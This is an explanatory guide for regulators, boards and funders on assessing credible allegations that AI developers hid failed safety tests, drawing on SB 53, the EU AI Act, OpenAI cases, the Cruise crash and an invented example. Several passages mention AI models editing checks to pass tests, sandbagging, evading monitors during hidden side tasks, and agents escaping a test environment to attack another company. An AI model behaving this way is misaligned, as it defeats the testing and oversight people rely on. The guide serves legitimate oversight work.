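# How overseers should handle credible reports that an AI developer concealed failed safety tests

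## Safety tests, disclosure duties and the bodies that receive allegations

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test each model for dangerous behaviour before release and often afterwards. The results affect whether the company releases the model, what safeguards it adds, and what it tells governments and customers. Outsiders see few of these tests and mostly rely on the company's account of them. Someone with inside knowledge may allege to an authority that this account is false because the developer hid a bad safety test result.

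A claim that an AI developer concealed failed safety tests is an allegation. An overseer is any body that can receive the allegation and act on it, including regulators, attorneys general, the company's board and its funders. What an overseer can do depends largely on which test the allegation concerns, whether the developer had a duty to disclose the result to anyone, and what powers the overseer has. Some overseers can write to ask for an answer but cannot compel one.

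### What developers test for

A test is safety-relevant if its result bears on whether a model can cause serious harm or escape its safeguards, so tests of translation or speed do not qualify.

Many of these tests measure dangerous capabilities, meaning the harmful things a model could do, or help someone do, without safeguards. Testers ask it questions that a weapons expert would struggle to answer, have it try to break into a mock computer network, or compare how far novices get through a laboratory procedure with and without its help. They often use a version of the model without its trained refusals, since a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. A high score counts as a failure only if it does not meet a standard that the developer, a law or an outside tester set beforehand, such as a published promise not to release a model above a certain score without stronger protections.

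Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. These protections also need testing. A "red team" of attackers working for the developer tries to extract forbidden answers by rewording, disguising or splitting up requests. Testers record how often the attacks work and how long it takes to find a successful one. The raw percentages can mislead. If a filter stops 98% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

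Testers also check whether a model obeys its instructions, and whether people would notice if it did not. They stage a task in which breaking a rule would help the model finish, then review what it did. For example, they might set a programming task where the model could pass a check by editing the check. To test monitoring, they tell the model to pursue a hidden side task while a person or a second model watches its actions and written reasoning, and they count how many attempts the watcher catches. These results are the hardest to interpret, because a model may recognise a staged scenario and behave better in it than it would in real use.

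The law specifies the dangers but leaves most of the choice of tests to developers. California's main statute is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. Its European counterpart is the EU AI Act, with a Code of Practice that details the Act's requirements for developers who sign the Code. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, compare the dangers listed in SB 53 and the Code. Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. SB 53 adds models that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own, and the Code adds harmful manipulation. The European rules would therefore cover a concealed failure on a manipulation test, but an overseer in California would need another basis for acting, such as a promise in the developer's own safety policy.

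### Who runs the tests and where the results go

The developer's own staff run most tests. Outside evaluators run some, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. All of these evaluators depend on the access the developer grants. Kodama and Chen set out the Code of Practice's standard for this access. Evaluators should have adequate computing power, documentation and staff, a recommended minimum of twenty business days with the model before release, and, where appropriate, a version with few safeguards. A signatory should also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

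Raw results stay in internal files, along with transcripts, scores and memos in which staff debate what the scores mean. Developers publish a selection of results alongside each new model in a system card, which some companies call a model card. Signatories of the Code also send the EU's AI Office a model report covering their risk assessment. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

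Detail drops out at each step, sometimes for good reason, since a full account of a bioweapons test could be dangerous. New York's forthcoming law lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, provided they justify the cuts and keep records, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But leaving out detail also makes it easy to lose a bad result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists pre-deployment testing among the areas where outsiders lack information. An allegation of concealment is usually a claim that a document shown to outsiders differs from the internal file in a way that mattered to whoever relied on that document.

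### What developers owe under European and Californian law

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. These companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, track and disclose serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, but Meta declined. Kodama and Chen note that a company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means and may receive more written demands from the regulator for documents or answers.

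These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The AI Office may therefore receive an allegation about an older model before its provider has to comply with the relevant duty.

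California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The duty to follow the framework matters most for hidden tests, because it lets the state enforce a promise that would otherwise be voluntary, such as "we will run this test before release". The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports under the two states' laws as identical, and in New York a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.

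Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the breaches that carry a penalty in California: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement that SB 53 bans, failing to disclose an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The section applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model has duties under SB 53 but does not face this penalty for breaching them.

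Both regimes set deadlines for reporting incidents. A frontier developer in California has 15 days to disclose a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Signatories to the Code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must also keep the documentation for at least five years, which helps if an investigation starts late.

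A failed test, however, is usually not an incident under either set of rules. The Code's deadlines apply to harm or a breach that has already happened, and SB 53 expressly excludes deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. Developers therefore have no general duty to notify an authority immediately when a test goes badly. They have to disclose the result in the system card, the model report or the quarterly summary, which come out more slowly, so an overseer who looks only for a missed incident deadline will often find nothing wrong.

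### Who can receive an allegation and what they can do

The overseers below differ most in whether they can force a developer to hand over its files. New York's powers under the RAISE Act begin on 1 January 2027.

| Overseer | Legal basis | Power to compel | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Documents, answers and access to the model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes: restriction, withdrawal or recall in serious cases |
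| California Attorney General | SB 53; state law on unfair business practices | Subpoenas under general state law | $1 million per violation of SB 53; $2,500 per unfair practice | Only through a court injunction |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | None beyond the filings developers owe it | None of its own | None |
| New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the state Attorney General | RAISE Act | Filings to the office; subpoenas by the Attorney General under general state law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the RAISE Act |
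| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Ban on deceptive practices, FTC Act, section 5 | Civil investigative demands | Over $50,000 per violation, mainly for breach of an earlier order or a rule | Only through an order or injunction against the deceptive practice |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Bans on fraud in the sale of securities | Subpoenas | A fixed sum per violation or the gain made, whichever is greater | None over models |
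| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | None | None | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | None | None | None |
| Company board | Company law and the company's charter | Internal records and staff | No fines, but it can dismiss executives | Yes |
| Funder | Contract | Whatever the contract grants | Withheld money; a claim for damages | Only if the contract provides it |

The AI Office is the only public body with every power in the table. Its order to withdraw a model is formally a request, but under Article 101 in the European Commission's text of July 2026, a developer risks a fine if it ignores the request, supplies incorrect or misleading information, or refuses access to a model. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million; for a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. California's maximum for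 the same company is $1 million per violation, and SB 53's penalty section has no rule for counting violations when, for example, one false sentence appears in four documents.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to these formal powers if the talks do not settle its concerns. That is sensible when a developer is honestly confused about what the Code requires, but it is poorly suited to concealment, because early talks may alert the developer to what it should hide.

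In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, including from members of the public, but cannot punish anyone, so an allegation made there must reach the Attorney General before it can lead to a penalty. SB 53's penalty section does not authorize halting a release. However, the California Attorney General lists an injunction among the remedies for unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and a lawyer for the state could argue that concealing a failed test is such a practice. In New York, the new office may share developers' reports and risk summaries with other agencies, including the state Attorney General.

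The FTC and the SEC have no mandate over AI safety. The FTC can act if the concealment misled customers who relied on a model's system card when buying it, and the SEC can act if it misled investors who bought shares. The SEC's fraud rules cover private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones, which matters because the AI industry has raised so much of its money privately.

The testing institutes have expertise but can't compel developers to cooperate. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that CAISI works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. An institute that ran the disputed test itself may hold the best evidence outside the company, but it would still need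 a regulator to act on that evidence.

A board can do more than most regulators, and act faster. Directors can read the internal file and stop a launch the same day. But they may not be independent, since the executives under suspicion may sit on the board or control what information reaches it. Investors and grant-makers have whatever powers they negotiated beforehand.

### Where federal legislation stands in December 2026

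Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. One of them, Erin Houchin, said that an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

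The bill as introduced would considerably change the American rows of the table. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes yearly outside audits for large developers and, for the very largest, a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

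In exchange, the July bill would preempt state law, meaning federal law would displace it. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. Trahan reversed course on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the bill would survive under the new outline, though the full text is not out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Some critics still attack a three-year freeze on state laws, but that term comes from a June discussion draft, and the July summary gives the preemption no end date.

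The present Congress ends in early January and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers and a Republican president can veto bills. The administration has meanwhile tried other approaches. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a July 2026 FTC proposal to treat some of them as impliedly preempted. Neither is a statute and neither repeals SB 53, so an overseer who has an allegation this month should work from current state law.

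### From allegation to decision

No frontier AI statute sets out every step from an allegation to a decision. The steps below resemble those that universities and research funders have long used for scientific misconduct, and they suit most of the overseers in the table.

1. Receipt. The overseer records the allegation and its date, stores any documents safely and restricts who knows the source's name. Whistleblowers, people who learned of the matter through work for or with the developer, have some legal protection in both California and the EU, and the AI Office runs an online channel for them.
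2. Triage. Staff sort allegations by credibility, danger, urgency and the body responsible, before anyone makes a finding. An allegation about investors may go to the SEC, and one about a broken framework to California's Attorney General.
3. Preliminary review. A short, limited check establishes whether the allegation warrants a formal investigation. Reviewers compare it with the system card and other published documents, and a regulator may send the developer a request for information.
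4. Formal investigation. The overseer opens a case, uses whatever compulsory powers it has and gives the developer a chance to answer. In the EU, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and hear its reply before it imposes a fine, under procedures that a regulation of July 2026 fills in. Where the danger will not wait, some overseers can order an interim measure, such as a temporary halt to a release.
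5. Outcome. The overseer clears the developer, demands corrections, refers the case elsewhere or seeks a penalty. The Commission sets its own fines, which the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase. California's Attorney General has to persuade a court first.

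## What counts as concealing a failed safety test

An allegation that a developer concealed a failed safety test makes five claims, and an overseer needs some evidence for each.

1. Test. The developer, or an evaluator working with it, ran a test.
2. Failure. The result missed a standard fixed beforehand.
3. Safety. The test was safety-relevant.
4. Reliance. Someone had a right to the result, or was relying on the developer's account of it.
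5. Knowledge. Whoever withheld or misstated the result knew of the failure.

No statute contains this list of five elements. Each law that an overseer might use requires only some of them, so an allegation that lacks one may still describe a breach, but a different breach that needs different evidence. For example, an investigator will waste weeks looking for a hidden test result if the developer's fault was that it never ran the test.

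### The test, the failure and its bearing on safety

A date, a model version and a score may be enough to prove that a test took place. Counting the tests is harder because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers repeat each task and then choose how to combine the attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) uses two methods. For challenges from hacking competitions, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each and reported how often the model would succeed at least once in twelve. For CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it reported the success rate of single attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10% if testers count single attempts, and about 72% if they count any success in twelve independent attempts. Anyone alleging concealment therefore has to identify the runs and the measure, or the developer may be able to answer truthfully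 that the model passed.

OpenAI also left six of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges out of that card, but it disclosed that it had run only 34 because of technical problems.

The standard for the failure element is usually in writing. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which is part of SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. The overseer therefore needs the version in force on the day of the test, which may not be the one on the company's website. If a threshold changed between a bad result and the release, the overseer has reason to ask why. A researcher's memo calling a score "worrying" is useful evidence, but it doesn't make the score a failure.

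How serious the danger must be depends on the law. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A hidden failure on a cyberattack test could plausibly meet that definition, but one on a test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager probably would not, so an overseer would have to turn to consumer law instead.

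### Who had a right to the result

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans also cover statements outside official filings, so a blog post or a sales presentation could breach them.

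The ban covers statements, so a developer that says nothing does not breach it. But a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. If a model fails a test in March and is released in June, the developer does not have to tell the public the result in April. If the report gives the good results and leaves out a bad one, though, it is very likely a misleading statement.

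The duty is weakest for models used only inside the company. Developers' summaries to the Office of Emergency Services stay confidential, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither the bill nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers must disclose about such models. An overseer would struggle to prove that a vague summary omitted required information.

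Some serious failures fall outside the disclosure rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, but this did not trigger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. If it hadn't, anyone alleging concealment would have had to point to a statement that the omission made misleading.

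European law provides a simpler basis for a penalty once the Commission has asked a developer a question. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer as well as a misleading one, such as a reply that reports only the two best of five test runs.

Consumer law also covers omissions. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on a Florida test under which a "representation, omission, or practice" is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The harm need not be catastrophic, and the penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

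Securities law distinguishes more sharply between silence and half-truth. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, forbids false statements of material fact and statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach this part of the rule. A developer therefore does not breach it by telling investors nothing about its cyberattack tests, but can breach it by telling them that its model passed and leaving out three failed runs.

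A grant agreement that entitles a funder to "all evaluation results" may give it a clearer claim than any of these statutes.

### What the developer knew

SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not contain the word "knowingly". It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that the model had passed, but never opened the results file, might lose the exemption. The Legislature added the exemption while the bill was under debate, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly. Florida's consumer law similarly treats a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

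Both laws can therefore apply to a careless falsehood, but an overseer who accuses a company of concealment needs to show more than carelessness. In a large company, the engineer who saw the failed run may never read the system card, and whoever wrote the card may have seen only a summary table. The best evidence therefore shows that one person knew both that the run had failed and that the card left it out. Earlier drafts of the card are a good place to look, because a result that appears in one draft and is missing from the next was probably removed by someone who had read it.

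### Reporting half of the results

Developers can also mislead by running or publishing only some of the tests a reader needs, even if they don't hide any particular result. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, examines a common form of this, in which some developers publish only results from a model without its safeguards and others publish only results from the finished product.

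Judging whether a model is safe requires testing both its dangerous abilities and its safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses harmful requests may be fit to offer through the company's own servers, but publishing its weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it, would be unsafe. A model that refuses almost nothing may be harmless because it knows too little to be dangerous, but the same weak safeguards would be a serious problem in a more capable successor.

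Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had disclosed about models released in 2024. In its o1 model card, OpenAI compared results from before and after safeguards in detail. Google reported only on the finished version of Gemini 1.5 and said, without giving a rate, that refusals had become more frequent. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models for weapons knowledge but did not report how the finished models performed. Meta published one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and it did not specify which version had been tested. DeepSeek's model card contained no safety evaluation.

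The researchers then ran a small experiment on four models. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, which the models rarely refused to answer. To measure willingness, they rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsafe requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
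| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a regulator treated 60% correct as too dangerous, a company that published only the knowledge scores would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally bad, and one that published only the refusals would make o1 look as safe as Gemini. The percentages are rough because they come from only 39 questions. The researchers also had to estimate the models' underlying knowledge from the released versions, because companies rarely share the versions without safeguards.

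The survey gives overseers a reason for caution, because if developers normally reported only one of the two kinds of test, a missing result is weak evidence that a company was hiding something. The evidence is much stronger if the developer ran both kinds, failed to meet a limit in the unpublished test, and presented the published one as conclusive in the system card. SB 53 does not mention the distinction, but the second draft of the EU's Code asked signatories to compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards.

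### Conduct that resembles concealment

When a developer redacts a document lawfully, readers can see that something has been removed. California's rule resembles New York's, but also allows redactions for cybersecurity and national security. The developer must keep the full text for five years. A developer may therefore withhold the details of a bioweapons test, but may not use the redaction to imply that the model passed. An overseer with the power to compel documents can determine whether a redaction was misleading by reading the unredacted copy.

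A developer that publishes its summary a week after release has missed a deadline. Whether it also concealed anything depends on what it knew and what it told people during that week. Customers who bought access then may have relied on an account that the developer knew was wrong.

A developer that never ran a test has not concealed a failed result, though it may have broken its own safety framework. If its system card describes the test as done, it has made a false statement. Overseers should still ask why the test was not run, since a company may skip a test because it expects to fail.

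Honest errors are common in work that moves this fast. Someone might copy the wrong column into a table, or a scoring program might mark successful attacks as failures. SB 53 protects the resulting statement if the developer didn't know it was wrong and the statement was reasonable. But if the developer leaves the wrong figure in place after someone at the company discovers the mistake, it is concealing the result.

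A model may also hide its abilities from the developer by doing worse on a test than it could, which is called sandbagging. The question came up with GPT-5.3-Codex because, as thezvi's newsletter post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* pointed out, it did poorly on tests of AI research skill although it was plainly a better programmer than its predecessor. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator brought in by OpenAI, found low rates of covert deception, similar to those of earlier models. A developer fooled by its own model reports a false result without knowing it, but may have to report the deception if it later finds out. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists, among the incidents that developers must report under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs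 outside tests designed to provoke it.

Ignoring a warning also differs from concealing a failed test. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the release on schedule, and the employees said that no extra security followed. OpenAI responded that it takes all such concerns seriously. The emails describe poor testing conditions, but not a failed result or a false account of one given to an outsider. They could still be evidence of concealment if OpenAI had later assured a regulator that it monitored its tests well, because they would help show that it knew otherwise.

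### Three recent cases at OpenAI

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only substitutes for a definitive test of such autonomy.

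OpenAI ran the safety tests and knew the results. Whether those results count as a failure depends on how one reads the framework. The Midas Project's allegation does not involve concealment, because OpenAI published the evidence in its system card, which describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to pass all its thresholds on all three cyberattack tests. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke a promise, which SB 53 penalises separately from concealment.

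thezvi agreed that OpenAI had broken its framework, but noted that the law was in effect punishing the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. That is a fair worry, and SB 53 does little to answer it, since its ceiling of $1 million per violation is the same for an open breach as for a hidden one. The complaint has no publicly known outcome. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, as Nolan reported, and the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 centres on the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

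Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 against OpenAI does not identify a safety test that the model failed, although the state's press release sounds closer to an allegation of concealment. The release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The complaint itself is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, and where it discusses testing, it alleges that OpenAI rushed. Florida alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, gave it one week of evaluation when it needed months, and overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The state also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. If that is true, the company misled its customers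 about how much testing it did.

One episode in the complaint comes closer to concealing a failed test. Florida alleges that in December 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that the directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. The directors had a right to a true account, so the reliance element is strong. But a feature can lack approval without having failed a test. Some of the evidence is also second-hand. The state draws heavily on press articles and pleads everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief", meaning it does not claim direct knowledge. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that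 it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

The third case is a failure that the developer acted on. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns raised by its researchers, as DT Next reported. Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", added that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. OpenAI knew that its model had failed a test that bears on safety, but it did not mislead anyone outside the company, because it announced the problem and kept the model back. An overseer who treated every bad result as a scandal would give developers a reason to stop making such announcements.

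### Cruise's account of a crash in 2023

One proven case of concealment by omission involves a self-driving car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met federal and state regulators the next day. They played a video of the crash and did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the whole video.

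The penalties came from four authorities over 13 months:

| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty |
| 14 November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

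The case involved a crash on a public road rather than a test, but its other elements would also apply to an AI case. The dragging plainly concerned safety, and the regulators were relying on Cruise's account to decide whether its cars could stay on the road. Cruise's written account of the collision could mislead even if every line was accurate, because it left out the dragging.

It was difficult to judge whether Cruise had knowingly concealed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging by the time of the meetings. Staff had relied on the video to show it to the regulators, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback. The firm blamed bad leadership and bad judgment, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators. Cruise still later admitted to submitting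 a false report. An overseer should not assume that a developer did nothing wrong just because no one planned a cover-up, or because the missing fact was somewhere in the material it handed over.

### An invented case

A single example makes an overseer's steps easier to follow. Larkfield is an invented AI developer in California. It is large enough that SB 53's heavier duties apply to it, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and sells its models to businesses in America and Europe. It plans to release a new model, Heron, in nine days.

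Larkfield's published framework includes a cyberattack test in which the model tries to break into 20 simulated company networks. Larkfield has promised not to release Heron without stronger safeguards if it breaks into more than ten. Staff ran the test five times, and Heron broke into 8, 9, 12, 13 and 14 networks. Three runs were over the limit, and so was the five-run average of 11.2. The system card, which Larkfield published when it announced the release date, reports only two runs, with scores of 8 and 9, and describes Heron as below the limit.

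A contractor who helped run the tests took screenshots of the internal results page, which shows all five scores. The contractor sends them to California's Attorney General with a short message alleging that Larkfield hid three of the scores.

| Element | What the allegation offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Screenshots of five runs | Whether the screenshots are genuine, and whether all five runs used the same version of Heron |
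| Failure | Three scores above a published limit | Whether the three runs were valid |
| Safety | A test of breaking into company networks | How well the simulated networks match real ones |
| Reliance | A public system card that reports two runs | Whether Larkfield told the EU's AI Office or any customer more |
| Knowledge | A results page that staff could open | Who chose the two runs, and why |

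Larkfield might have an innocent explanation. Perhaps a technician left a password in a readable file during three of the runs, which made the networks too easy to enter, and staff threw those results out. Or perhaps the three high scores came from a version of Heron without safeguards, and the two published scores came from the finished product. Either account would weaken the claim that Larkfield knowingly hid a failure, but wouldn't fully excuse the card, since a reader would want to know that three other runs existed and why Larkfield left them out.

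## Judging credibility and ranking allegations by urgency

Larkfield plans to release Heron in nine days, so California's Attorney General has to decide what to do before anyone can establish whether the contractor's allegation is true. How much evidence the office needs depends on the action it is considering. It needs much less to justify checking a system card than to ask a court to stop a release, and the contractor can deserve protection without proving the allegation.

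### Four standards of evidence

| Standard | What it justifies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | Protecting the person who reported | Good grounds, at the time, for thinking the information true |
| Credible and specific | A preliminary review | Enough detail for staff to know what to check |
| Prima facie | An interim measure | Facts that point to a breach unless the developer can answer them |
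| Standard of proof | A finding and a penalty | In most American civil cases, that the breach is more likely than not |

A source's protected status is not evidence against the developer, because protection depends on what the source reasonably believed. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true when they reported it, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a guide from a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies. They don't need proof, and they stay protected if they make an honest mistake. If Larkfield turned out to have an innocent explanation for leaving out Heron's three high scores, the contractor would still have had good reason to report them.

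An allegation is credible and specific if it is plausible and staff can name a record that would confirm or refute it. American rules on research misconduct use almost the same phrase to define when a university must open an inquiry. "Larkfield is hiding something about Heron" gives staff nothing to look up, but "Heron broke into 14 networks in its fifth run" points them to a log. An allegation can meet this standard and still be false, and one that falls short may need only a phone call to the source to meet it. *Management of Allegations* (2024), a directive of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets no threshold for accepting an allegation. If one is too vague to act on, NRC staff first ask the source for more detail.

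*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie ("at first sight") finding that the developer broke the AI Act, but it does not define "prima facie". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the term for a different purpose, which is deciding whether a worker's complaint of retaliation deserves investigation. The worker must give facts suggesting that they raised a safety concern or did something similar, that the employer acted against them, and that the people responsible knew of the concern and acted partly because of it. In 2024, only 41% of the retaliation concerns from reactor sites met this test, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*.

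An overseer could do the same by asking for at least one fact supporting each of the five elements of concealment. Heron would be weak on the knowledge element.

The standard of proof applies at the end of a case, after the developer has responded. An American prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit. The EU's regulation sets no standard of proof for the Commission's final decision.

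Only the civil standard of proof translates easily into a percentage. The reasonable belief standard depends on what the source knew, and a prima facie case may look strong only because the developer has not yet replied.

### What raises or lowers credibility

Evidence supports an allegation to the extent that the overseer would be more likely to see it if the allegation were true than if it were false.

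| Feature | Raises credibility | Lowers credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The source ran the test or opened the results | The source heard about it from a colleague |
| Detail | Run dates, model version, scoring method | "The safety tests went badly" |
| Documents | Original files, or the place where the developer keeps them | Retyped figures or cropped images |
| Corroboration | Someone else saw the results separately | Someone else repeats the source's account |
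| Innocent explanations | The source raises them and can answer them | The evidence would look the same if they were true |
| Motive | The source risks a career by reporting | The source gains from the accusation, and nobody can check it independently |

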